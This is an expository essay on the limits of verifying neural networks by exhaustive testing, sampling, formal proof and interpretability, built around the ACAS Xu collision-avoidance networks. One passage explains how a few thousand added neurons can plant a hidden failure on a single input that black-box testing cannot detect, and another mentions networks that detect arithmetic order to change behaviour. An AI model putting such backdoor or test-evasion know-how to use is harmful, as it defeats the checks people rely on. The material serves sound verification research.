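# Can a learned system be verified by complete simulation? Exhaustive testing, sampling, proof and interpretability

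## What it would mean to verify a learned system completely

To verify a learned system completely would be to establish that a program whose behaviour comes from data, such as a neural network, behaves acceptably on every input it may meet. A training procedure adjusts the program's numerical parameters, called weights, until its outputs fit a set of examples. People can seldom read the resulting weights as rules, but they can run the program and look at its output. A neural network is a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, so running it on one input simulates it perfectly on that input. An engineer who simulates a bridge has to ask how closely the model resembles the bridge, but that question hardly arises here because the simulation runs the network itself. The difficulty is that each run checks only one input, while a claim of safety covers them all.

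Even the single run is perfect only if it runs the deployed program on the hardware and software used in deployment. Computers round the result of each arithmetic step, so the order of the steps can change the answer. In one common number format and rounding mode, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ comes out as 0 and 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 as 1, and parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, therefore treat the deployed network as a different mathematical object from the network on paper, with a set of possible outputs for each input. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of the operations and change their behaviour accordingly, which an analysis of the network on paper misses. One run per input is enough if the order of operations is fixed, but a single input may need several runs if the order varies.

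### The claim to be verified

A small network from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, shows what such a claim looks like in full. The system's designers computed a table of scores in advance, one for each manoeuvre in each situation, but the table was too big for existing avionics. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) describes training neural networks to approximate it. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues worked with an early prototype made of 45 small networks. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each returns five scores, for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees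 per second and a strong one is 3. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks runs.

A *learned system* is a program with parameters fitted to data, together with any tools or loop it runs in. Here that means the 45 networks, the switch between them, and the loop that calls them every second as the aircraft move. The *input domain* is the set of inputs that a claim covers. A *specification* is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs.

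Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks. One of them requires that, even if the previous advisory was "weak right", a nearby intruder should bring about the advice "strong left". Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, give its domain in numbers. The intruder is between 2,000 and 7,000 feet away, at an angle between −0.4 and −0.14 radians, on a heading within about a hundredth of a radian of the opposite one; the aircraft itself flies at 100 to 150 feet per second and the intruder at no more than 150. Call this five-dimensional box X, the network f, and the property "strong left has the lowest score" P. The claim is then:

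*for all x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P.*

In their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) express the claim to be verified as an implication: if x lies in X, then f(x) lies in a set Y of acceptable outputs. One counterexample refutes the claim, but testing individual points proves it only if the tests cover every point in X, and a box of real numbers has infinitely many.

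A proof of the claim is only as useful as P. In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso observe that people use neural networks exactly where they have only examples and no logical specification of correctness, so partial specifications are usually the best available. Partial specifications can also be wrong. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026) checked the ten aircraft properties against the five reference tables, one for each previous advisory, and four of the properties failed on at least one table. This is partly because Katz and colleagues had stated several of the properties for only one of the 45 networks, and the later check applied them more widely. But the networks are supposed to imitate the tables, and a set of networks that met all ten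 properties everywhere would have to depart from the tables. People who know about aircraft have to decide whether the table or the property is at fault, because no verifier can.

### Three meanings of complete simulation

When someone calls the complete simulation of a learned system possible, or impossible, it is worth asking which of three things they mean.

They may mean *exhaustive testing*, which means running the system on every input in the domain and checking each output. This can be done for the aircraft network if it is modified. Jia and Rinard trained networks for a version of the same task and added a step in front that rounds each reading to the nearest value on a grid. That leaves 860,672 possible inputs, and the smaller of their two networks ran on all of them in 0.384 seconds on a single processor core. The researchers could then check any specification about single input-output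 pairs against the finished list. The result holds only for the network with the rounding step. The method also depends on the input being just five coarse readings; images and text have far too many possible inputs to test.

Complete verification could also mean tracking every internal state. Neuroscientists can record only some of the neurons in a brain, with noise, for a limited number of stimuli. The essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* points out that researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, without noise, on as many inputs as they like, and can repeat the recording on neurons that have not changed. They also have all the weights. A run of one of the aircraft networks produces 300 intermediate values, so complete simulation in this sense is routine. But the record of a run, like the output, covers only one input, and it does not by itself explain how the network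 computes. According to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), neuroscientists have learned that the activity of individual neurons in response to a given input is often not enough to understand how a system computes.

The most demanding meaning of complete verification includes the world outside the program. When the aircraft network advises a turn, the aircraft moves, and the next five readings depend on how it moved. The "strong left" specification leaves this out because it concerns only one execution of the network. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, stress that such properties do not show that aircraft avoid each other, which is the purpose of the system. To study collisions, they had to add a model of flight in which the intruder holds a straight course at constant speed, the sensors have no noise,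 and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and at once. Real flights don't fully match these assumptions, so the simulation of the surroundings may be inaccurate even though the network itself can be simulated exactly.

How much of the world a model must contain is open to argument. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes that a verifier show that a system satisfies a specification relative to a *world model*, a description of how the system's environment behaves. The world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible, but it need not model the whole world. This makes verification more practical, since a proof about collisions can leave out the colour of the aircraft. Someone must still justify each omission, and a good record of prediction is not enough to justify it. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey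 of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, Yu (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can lead to unsafe decisions.

*Complete simulation* in the full sense combines exhaustive testing with a faithful model of every environment the system could meet. Arguments about it often concern only one of these parts. For example, the number of possible images is irrelevant to whether a controller with five rounded inputs can be tested exhaustively. Testing every combination of those inputs, however quickly, does not show what happens if the aircraft responds late.

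### Sampling, formal verification and interpretability

*Sampling* means running the system on inputs drawn from a distribution and inferring a failure rate. For the aircraft network, one would draw encounters at random, run the network on each, and divide the number of bad advisories by the number of runs. The resulting rate has a margin of error and applies to the distribution sampled. It may not hold if the *deployment distribution*, the inputs and situations the system meets in real use and how often each occurs, is different. Mangal and colleagues also object that when failures are unlikely, an accurate estimate may require an impractical number of samples.

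*Formal verification* produces a mathematical proof that the specification holds for every input in the domain. It usually does so by reasoning about whole sets of inputs at once, for example by computing, for each score, a range guaranteed to contain every value the score can take in the box X. If the range for "strong left" lies entirely below the other four, the claim is proved for infinitely many points without running the network on any of them. If the ranges overlap, the claim may still be true, because the computed ranges can be wider than the real ones. Liu and colleagues therefore allow a verifier three results: the property holds, it is violated, or the answer is unknown. A verifier is *sound* if it never reports that a false property is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether the property holds. Definitions of completeness vary, however. Szász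 and colleagues count a verifier as complete if it confirms every true property. By that standard, a search that returns "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is complete, even though that result doesn't prove the property. Safety depends on soundness, which is always relative to some version of the network. Szász and colleagues object that existing verifiers are sound for the theoretical network but not for the deployed one.

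*Mechanistic interpretability* explains a network's behaviour by the computations its weights carry out. Earlier work on explanation related inputs to outputs, for instance to explain why a program refused someone a loan, while mechanistic work, as The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes it, looks for relations between the elements inside. In *Zoom In* (2020), an early statement of this approach, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues asked what would follow from treating single neurons, and even single weights, as worth serious investigation. This work produces an explanation, which can support either of the other kinds of conclusion. If a researcher found a group of neurons in the aircraft network that computes whether the two flight paths cross, that might shorten a proof by reducing the cases that need separate treatment, or help to estimate how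 often the advice is wrong. It would guarantee nothing until someone showed that those neurons govern the advice throughout X.

These approaches differ in whether they use only a system's inputs and outputs (*black-box*) or also its weights and internal activations (*white-box*). Sampling is black-box, as are the methods reviewed in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021). Interpretability is white-box by definition. Formal verification of networks is mostly white-box too, but it doesn't have to be. Jia and Rinard tested their network without using its weights or activations, and their result is as conclusive as a proof because they ran every rounded input.

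### Worst-case and average-case claims

The claim "for all x in X, f(x) satisfies P" is a *worst-case* claim. An *average-case* claim is that, when x is drawn from a distribution D, the probability that f(x) violates P is at most some small number ε. A worst-case claim does not depend on how often each input in X occurs. An average-case claim does, so it can become false without any change in the network if traffic patterns shift or an opponent starts to choose the inputs.

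Mangal and colleagues argue for verifying average-case rather than worst-case robustness. They reason that inputs come from a random process, so a network that fails only on very unlikely inputs might reasonably count as robust. Training is also random, which makes it highly unlikely that a trained network is correct on every input. If they are right, most worst-case claims about large input domains are false, and confirming this tells an engineer little about how the system will perform.

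Averages can mislead, however. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the aircraft networks with the reference tables state by state. The networks agreed with the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where it calls for a turn. Some of the gap may reflect a difference in versions, since the prototype networks distinguish nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and the tables distinguish ten. Even so, an overall accuracy figure mostly measures performance in states that need no action, because those states make up a large part of the table.

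Bak and Tran tested this more directly. They ran 1.5 million simulated encounters from random starting points across the operating range, and repeated this a hundred times for each of two kinds of encounter. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch of 1.5 million contained about 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft also converging vertically, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs, so a tester who ran a single batch would have had more than a 90% chance of seeing none. Bak and Tran also searched backwards from collision states to the situations that lead to them, and usually found a failure of the original system within a minute. This search found failures in a region that the random runs had missed. In the random collisions between vertically converging aircraft, the aircraft carrying the system never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whatever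 the intruder's speed, but the search found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

In one of the cases they found, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the system commanded a turn that brought it back. Evaluators of collision avoidance systems commonly compare the number of near collisions with and without the system over many simulations. This comparison can hide such a case entirely, because a system can reduce the total while causing some collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Comparing totals is arguably the right way to decide whether to install the system at all, but it is poor evidence that the system will not steer one aircraft into another.

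How much a rare failure matters depends on how severe it is and how many chances it has to occur. Bad film recommendations at a rate of seven in 150 million would not be worth investigating. If real encounters ended in collision at that rate, the chance of at least one collision in ten million encounters would be more than one in three. Real encounters do not follow Bak and Tran's uniform distribution, so the true rate could be much lower or much higher. An average-case claim therefore needs evidence about how real encounters are distributed as well as about the network.

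## How many runs an exhaustive test would need

If an input consists of several numbers, the number of runs in an exhaustive test is the product of how many values each can take. A test that takes minutes for one number may therefore be impractical for five.

### Numbers and images

A number in the common 32-bit format has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. A developer notes in a comment in Oil Shell's *float test.cc*, a short program about printing numbers, that testing all of them took 12 minutes on a single processor thread. A few hundred threads would cut that to seconds.

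Engineers check mathematical software in this way. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (2025), Gladman, Innocente and colleagues ran the one-input functions of 13 software libraries, such as sine and logarithm, on every 32-bit number and compared the results with a more precise calculation. The largest error reported for each of these functions is therefore the true maximum. All the one-input functions in LLVM's library returned the closest possible 32-bit number every time. In several other libraries, the Bessel functions, which physicists use to describe waves, were off by millions of units in the last binary digit. *RLIBM-32* (2021) presents ten functions that are correct on all 32-bit inputs, and reports that several functions in older libraries gave wrong results on several million inputs, or roughly one in a thousand. A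 random test of ten thousand inputs would probably have found some of those errors, but only the full test could show that the new functions had none.

Even an exhaustive test applies only to the conditions in which it ran. AMD's hyperbolic tangent function was correct on every input when the processor rounded to the nearest number, but Gladman and colleagues found a wrong result for an input near 9.01 when the processor rounded towards zero. They also warn that the same program can return different results on Intel and AMD processors, which implement certain instructions differently.

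A function with two 32-bit inputs has up to 2⁶⁴ input pairs. A single thread that takes 12 minutes for every 2³² runs would need about 98,000 years to test them all. Gladman and colleagues consider this infeasible for academic researchers, though a company with a hundred thousand spare threads might do it in a year. Their program instead tests random inputs in each part of the range, keeps the parts with the largest errors, divides those further, and tests every input in a part once it is small enough. This search can miss the worst input, so for two-input functions the largest error it finds is only a lower bound on the maximum error.

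If each of the aircraft networks' five inputs is a 32-bit number, there are 2¹⁶⁰, or about 10⁴⁸, possible combinations. Testing Jia and Rinard's small network on all of them would take about 2×10³⁴ years at the speed of its exhaustive test. Limiting the test to the box X of the "strong left" specification would still leave more than 10³⁴ combinations. Jia and Rinard's rounding step cut the number of distinct inputs by a factor of more than 10⁴².

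Testing every possible image would take far more runs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, about the size of an icon, has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. That gives 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible images. Reducing every pixel to black or white still leaves 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸.

One response is to test a narrower claim. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues asked only whether a network gives the same label to all images in a small neighbourhood of one chosen image, where a person would see no difference. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a search in steps of one unit would cover the neighbourhood completely, but they call such a search impractical. If each of the 3,072 values may move up or down by one unit, the neighbourhood contains 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images. The number falls to a manageable 3×10¹¹ or so if at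 most two values may change, even if they can change to anything. An exhaustive test of an image network is therefore possible for some narrow claims, but these must limit how many values change at once, not just the size of the changes.

### Language models

A language model reads and writes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The example here is a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that uses 10¹¹ of its parameters for each token. It performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so processing one token takes about 2×10¹¹ operations. The estimates below are calculated from these round figures and are not published measurements.

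A tester can avoid repeating work on prompts that begin the same way by storing the model's intermediate results. For example, the tester can reuse the results for "the cat" in every prompt that starts with those two tokens. Each new prompt then requires processing only its last token, so testing all prompts of k tokens takes about 100,000ᵏ × 2×10¹¹ operations. Processing the shorter prompts along the way adds almost nothing to this total.

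Testing every three-token prompt would take about 2×10²⁶ operations, fewer than were used to train some existing models. In July 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used in AI, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ operations. The comparison is approximate, because Epoch AI infers some models' figures from benchmark scores and labels many of its estimates low-precision or speculative. Still, a company that can train a frontier model could apparently run one on every three-token prompt. A person judging one output per second would need about 32 million years to check all 10¹⁵ outputs, so the test would need a specification that a program can check.

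An exhaustive test of four-token prompts would take 2×10³¹ operations, as many as 40,000 training runs of that size. According to Epoch AI, the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Even if that growth continued, each additional token of prompt length would take about seven more years.

Physics sets a limit as well. Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, started from a theorem of quantum mechanics by which a system with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. The matter in the observable universe has an energy of about ρc² × c³t³, where ρ is its average density, c the speed of light and t the age of the universe. Multiplying by t/ħ gives the number of operations since the big bang:

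*operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰.*

Testing every 22-token prompt would take about 2×10¹²¹ operations, which is more than this. Twenty-two tokens is about the length of a sentence.

Lloyd's figure is rough because he ignored factors of up to about ten and used a simplified history of the universe. But each additional token multiplies the number of runs by 100,000, so an error of that size in his bound would change the input length at which testing exceeds it by only one token. Waiting would not help much either, because in Lloyd's model the number of operations grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times older could have performed a hundred times as many. The comparison also understates the work of testing, because Lloyd counts elementary logical operations and a single multiplication takes many of those.

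Real use also involves longer prompts, and there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Most are gibberish, so a tester could limit the claim to ordinary text. If only ten tokens were plausible at each position, the computation needed would pass Lloyd's bound at 109 tokens instead of 22. But this narrower claim would not cover users who deliberately type gibberish to make the model fail.

The count so far also leaves out the answers. A single run produces only the probabilities of the next token, and a system that draws tokens at random can give many answers to one prompt. Checking them all requires following every branch, so checking all 22-token answers to one-token prompts takes as much computation as testing all 22-token prompts. Many systems draw only from the most likely tokens, but ten options at each step still allow 10¹⁰⁰ different answers of 100 tokens. The random number generator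 may reduce the number of possible answers. If a 64-bit starting number determines all the draws, one prompt has at most 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8×10¹⁹, answers. A system that always picks the most likely token gives one answer per prompt if its arithmetic is repeatable.

An agent calls a language model repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a web browser, and adds the tools' replies to the model's input. If each step returned one of only 1,000 possible replies, a 40-step task would have 10¹²⁰ possible histories, even with the first instruction fixed. A web page can contain almost any text, so the actual number of possible replies is far greater than 1,000.

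### Why a black-box tester cannot skip an input

These counts matter because, without further knowledge of the system, a tester cannot run part of the domain and safely infer the rest. Suppose a tester has run a network on every input in a domain except one, x*, and every output was acceptable. A second network could give the same outputs on all the tested inputs but fail on x*. Since the test results would be identical, a tester who declared the first network safe on that evidence would have to declare the second safe too, and would be wrong.

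A sound black-box verifier can therefore confirm that a network is safe only after running every input. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states a slightly weaker form of this result for language models, that in the worst case the number of queries must grow at least in proportion to the size of the domain. If only one of N inputs is bad, a tester who runs m of them chosen at random misses it with probability 1 − m/N, so a 99% chance of finding it still requires running 99% of the domain. Random testing needs far fewer runs when failures are common, as with the older mathematical functions.

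The second network is easy to build. For images with whole-number pixel values, consider the quantity

*max(0, 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xᵢ\*|),*

where the sum runs over all the values in the image. It equals 1 for the image x* and 0 for every other image, because any other image differs from x* by at least one whole unit somewhere. About 6,000 extra neurons of the most common kind can compute it for a 32 by 32 colour image. If an engineer connects the result to a wrong label with a large enough weight, the network fails on that one image and behaves exactly as before on the other 10⁷³⁹⁸.

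Ordinary training may never produce a network like this. But someone with access to the weights could add such a failure deliberately, and no realistic number of clean outputs would rule it out. The bound does not apply to white-box methods, because an inspector who can read the weights might notice the extra neurons. However, these methods have computational limits of their own.

Some domains are small enough to test exhaustively. A network that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder after division by 113 has 12,769 possible inputs, which a laptop can run almost instantly. Interpretability researchers often study networks trained on such small tasks, and for some small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, running every input serves as a brute-force proof. In larger domains, a tester can skip inputs only by knowing something that connects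 the result on one input to the results on others.

### Checkers: proving a claim without visiting every position

Checkers has about 5×10²⁰ possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer et al., 2007) proves that neither side can force a win from the starting position, and the proof did not require examining most of those positions.

They enumerated every position with ten or fewer pieces, 3.9×10¹³ in all, and determined whether each was a win, a loss or a draw. They began with one piece on the board, where the result is obvious, and added pieces one at a time, using the earlier results at each stage. They also searched forward from the start of the game until each line of play reached a position whose value they already knew. This search examined roughly 10¹⁴ positions. Together, the two parts covered less than a millionth of all possible positions.

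The saving comes from the claim Schaeffer and colleagues chose to prove. Showing that a player can always avoid losing requires considering every move the opponent might make, but only one good reply to each. Positions that arise only from other replies can be ignored. The proof therefore does not give the right move in every position, and if the opponent makes a losing mistake, it may not show how to win. Schaeffer and colleagues call the game *weakly solved*. To solve it *strongly*, they would have had to compute a result for all 5×10²⁰ positions, and they estimated that storing these results would take about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression.

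Someone testing a learned controller can reduce the number of runs in the same way, by ignoring states that the controller's own choices never lead to, but must still consider everything the surroundings might do. The rules of checkers specify every legal move an opponent can make, but no such list exists for what pilots, weather or computer users might do. Size also limits the method in games. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess has between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁵⁰ positions and expected it to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology.

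An enumeration this large can also contain errors. The computation began in 1989 and ran almost continuously on dozens of computers, and the researchers worried about programming mistakes and corrupted data. They checked their results for consistency, and others have independently confirmed some of the computations. They also argued that an isolated error deep in the search would be very unlikely to change the final result. That argument is reasonable for the claim that perfect play ends in a draw, but it would be weaker for a safety claim, which one wrongly recorded position could make false.

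### Symbolic model checking: covering states without listing them

Checkers required a computer to visit positions one at a time, but designers of digital circuits can often avoid checking states individually. A circuit's state is the set of zeros and ones it holds at a given moment, and *model checking* determines whether every state the circuit can reach satisfies a specification. The number of states can double with each added bit, so a program that lists them soon runs out of memory.

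Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, described sets of states by formulas instead. For a circuit with 100 bits, the formula "the first bit is 0" describes about 6×10²⁹ states in five words. They stored the formulas as *binary decision diagrams*, which are flow charts of yes-or-no questions about individual bits, with identical parts merged. (Boniol and colleagues used the same kind of diagram to compress the aircraft tables.) To find all the states a circuit can reach, the program starts with a diagram of the initial states. Each step processes the whole set at once, adding every state the circuit can reach in one more step, and the program repeats this until the diagram stops changing.

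Burch and colleagues tested the method on simple processor circuits with four registers, which hold the numbers a processor is working on. With 12 bits in each register, such a circuit has about 1.5×10²⁹ reachable states. The diagram describing how a circuit moves from one state to the next grew only in proportion to the number of bits per register. For an 8-bit version, the diagram had 42,000 nodes and the check took about 22 minutes on a workstation of the time.

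The method verifies a circuit as completely as testing every state separately would, so a huge number of states does not by itself make complete verification impossible. But it depends on the regularity of these circuits, in which each bit position works almost independently of the others, with little more than a carry bit passing between neighbours. Burch and colleagues warn that the diagram would quickly become unmanageable if the circuit could also multiply, because multiplication passes much more information between positions. They do not claim any improvement in the worst case.

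This is a bad sign for neural networks, which consist mostly of multiplications and additions. It is not conclusive, because a trained network multiplies by fixed weights, which is simpler than multiplying two numbers that both vary. But training does not guarantee the regular structure that made the circuits tractable.

### Testing a grid

For systems whose inputs vary continuously, such as the distance to an aircraft, a limit on how fast the output can change allows a tester to run a grid of points and draw conclusions about the gaps. Let m(x) be the *margin* by which the network meets its specification at x. For the "strong left" specification, the margin is the gap between the score for "strong left" and the lowest of the other four scores, and it is positive wherever the network gives the required advice. A number L is a *Lipschitz constant* for m if

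*|m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the domain,*

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between x and y, measured here as the largest difference in any one coordinate. On a grid with spacing h, every point of the domain lies within h/2 of a grid point, so the margin there can be at most L·h/2 lower than at that grid point. If the margin exceeds L·h/2 at every grid point, it is positive everywhere, and finitely many runs have proved a claim about infinitely many inputs.

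If the five aircraft inputs run from 0 to 1, L is 10, and the margin on the grid always stays above 0.1, a spacing of 0.02 is enough. This gives 50 values for each input and 50⁵, or about 310 million, runs, which would take Jia and Rinard's small network a little over two minutes at the speed given earlier. If the smallest margin were half as large, the spacing would also have to halve, and the number of runs would rise 32-fold. The number of points grows as (1/h)ᵈ, where h is the spacing and d is the number of inputs. An image with 3,072 values would need about 10⁵²¹⁹ points at the same spacing, so this method too works only for systems with few inputs. It also fails wherever the margin shrinks to zero, as it must along any boundary where the correct advice changes.

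The tester also needs to know L, which no set of runs can establish. The steepest change seen between grid points is only a lower bound, because the network could have a narrow spike in one of the gaps. This is the continuous version of the problem of the single unqueried input. Huang and colleagues faced the same problem when they replaced a continuous neighbourhood with a finite set of test points. Their search is exhaustive only on the assumption that no label change goes undetected between neighbouring points.

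A trustworthy value of L therefore has to come from the weights or from a design that limits the slope. One simple method is to calculate the most that each layer can magnify a difference and multiply these maximums together. The product is a safe upper bound but often much too large, because the method assumes that every layer magnifies the same difference by its maximum. If the factor for each of ten layers is twice as large as necessary, L comes out about 1,000 times too large, and a five-input grid needs about 10¹⁵ times as many points.

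Developers can train a network to have a small L, but this makes it less accurate. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the approach is poorly suited to transformers. A transformer uses attention, a mechanism that selects which earlier tokens to use at each point in a text, and keeping L small stops it from concentrating on a few tokens. A Lipschitz constant also depends on distances between the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, while a specification concerns the text itself. Adding the word "not" to an instruction changes very little of the text, yet the model's answer may need to change completely.

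## What complexity theory rules out and what it leaves open

A verifier that can read the weights can check many inputs at once. In the aircraft networks, the only nonlinear step is the *ReLU*, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. For all inputs that send negative numbers to the same ReLUs, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. Checking whether any of these inputs violates a specification made of linear inequalities is then a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly even with thousands of variables. Because there are finitely many patterns of ReLUs, the verifier can cover infinitely many inputs by checking a finite number of cases.

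Each ReLU is either active or inactive, so the 300 ReLUs in one aircraft network allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 2×10⁹⁰, activation patterns. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It helps answer whether a verifier can always avoid going through them all.

### A network that encodes a logical formula

*NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Does this network have a bad input in X?" belongs to NP, roughly because a bad input serves as the proof, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete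 problem has a polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved it.

Researchers often call verification NP-complete, although strictly the term applies to the search for a bad input. A single bad input proves that a network is unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a safe network is safe.

The best-known NP-complete problem is *3SAT*. It asks whether some choice of true and false for a list of variables satisfies a formula made of clauses such as "A or not B or C", all of which must hold. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network. Let the inputs a, b and c be 1 for true and 0 for false. The network computes, for this clause,

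*y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − (1 − b) − c) = 1 − max(0, b − a − c).*

The clause is false only if A is false, B is true and C is false. In that case b − a − c is 1, so y is 0. In the other seven cases b − a − c is zero or negative, so y is 1. Each clause needs one ReLU, and the network outputs the sum of the y values, which equals m exactly when all m clauses hold. A verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches m can therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable. If it could do this in polynomial time for every network, it could be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

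The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, and an input of ½ for every variable makes y equal 1 for every clause of every formula. The construction has to exclude such inputs. Katz and colleagues added a few ReLUs per input for this purpose, but Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, an expanded version of *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), showed that the original addition excludes nothing between 0 and 1. Their replacement requires

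*max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ = 0,*

which holds only for x = 0 and x = 1. They also filled a gap in the proof that the problem is in NP. The original proof offered a bad input as the thing to check, without showing that such an input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used the pattern of ReLU states instead, which is always short, and checked it with a linear program. The theorem survived both corrections. Their argument also shows that the problem takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

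Restricting the network's structure does not help much. Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, for networks with one hidden layer and one output. For the clause above, such a network computes

*|a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − max(0, b − a − c).*

Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, so there are seven ReLUs in all. With inputs between 0 and 1, the output reaches 3/2 only at the seven combinations of 0 and 1 that make the clause true. The problem also stays hard when each weight must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

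In these hard examples, the number of inputs grows with the formula. If all 300 ReLUs were in a single layer of a network with five inputs, at most about 2×10¹⁰ of the 2³⁰⁰ patterns could occur, because 300 flat boundaries divide five-dimensional space into at most that many pieces. The theorem is therefore much more worrying for networks that take images as input than for a controller with a few sensor readings.

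### Counting bad inputs and verifying rounded arithmetic

An average-case claim allows some failures, but calculating the exact failure rate is at least as hard as checking whether there are any failures, because it requires counting the bad inputs. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, proved that this counting problem is *#P-complete*, or as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3SAT formula. The proof assumes that inputs come from a finite grid, and for simplicity it uses only the values 0 and 1, so that each solution of the formula corresponds to one bad input.

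Marzari and colleagues also wrote a program that counts the bad inputs exactly, by splitting the input domain until each part contains only good inputs or only bad ones. It took more than three hours on small networks with two inputs, and on similar networks with five inputs it had not finished after 24 hours. Their approximate method took about two hours on the five-input networks. It repeatedly splits the domain so that sampled bad inputs fall evenly on both sides, keeps one side at random, and counts exactly once the remaining part is small. It then scales up that count to estimate the total.

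For one aircraft network, this method found with at least 99 per cent confidence that between 2.35 and 5.22 per cent of the domain violates a certain property. For another property, which holds without exception, it returned a range of 0 to 2.26 per cent on one of the networks, so it could not distinguish a network that always satisfies the property from one that violates it on 2 per cent of inputs. Allowing a margin of error makes the average-case question much easier, but the margin may be larger than the failure rate that matters.

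Accounting for the exact arithmetic of the deployed network makes verification more difficult. Engineers often *quantise* a network, replacing its numbers with ones of a few bits, commonly 4 to 8, so that it runs faster. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, proved that verifying such a network exactly as it runs is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include everything in NP, as well as determining whether a player in certain games can win however the opponent plays.

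The result depends on how Henzinger and colleagues set up the problem. They let specifications combine the bits of several outputs with logical operations, and they make the number of bits per value part of the input, written in binary. A width of a million bits then takes only 20 binary digits to state, and the proof uses extremely wide values to represent exponentially many cases at once. If the width is fixed at eight bits, an input that violates the specification is short and easy to check, so the problem is in NP. The theorem therefore does not show that an ordinary 8-bit network is harder to verify than the same network with exact arithmetic.

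### Why hard problems are often solvable

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, as most researchers believe, every complete verifier takes more than polynomial time on some family of networks, but these may be networks nobody would train, such as those that encode 3SAT formulas.

The history of 3SAT is a good reason not to infer practical impossibility from such a result. Chip designers routinely use programs called *SAT solvers* on formulas with very many variables. A solver picks a value for one variable and works out which other values this forces. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the few choices responsible and adds a clause that forbids that combination. This clause can rule out a vast number of assignments without the solver trying them.

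In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek used this approach to prove that any division of the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups leaves at least one group containing numbers a, b and c with a² + b² = c². There are about 10²³⁵⁵ such divisions, far more than the number of operations in Lloyd's estimate for the universe. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores.

Verifiers for neural networks can make similar savings. To prove the "strong left" property, Katz and colleagues' program split cases 227,002 times, rather than 2³⁰⁰ times. They found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough for the possible ranges of values to determine the states of all the others. The program still ran out of time on a property with a larger input domain.

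How a problem is stated to a solver can matter as much as its complexity class. Henzinger and colleagues tested whether changing each pixel of an image by up to four units could change the answer of a 6-bit network that reads handwritten digits. The same underlying solver settled this for one of 97 images with an older translation into logic, and for 54 with their improved translation.

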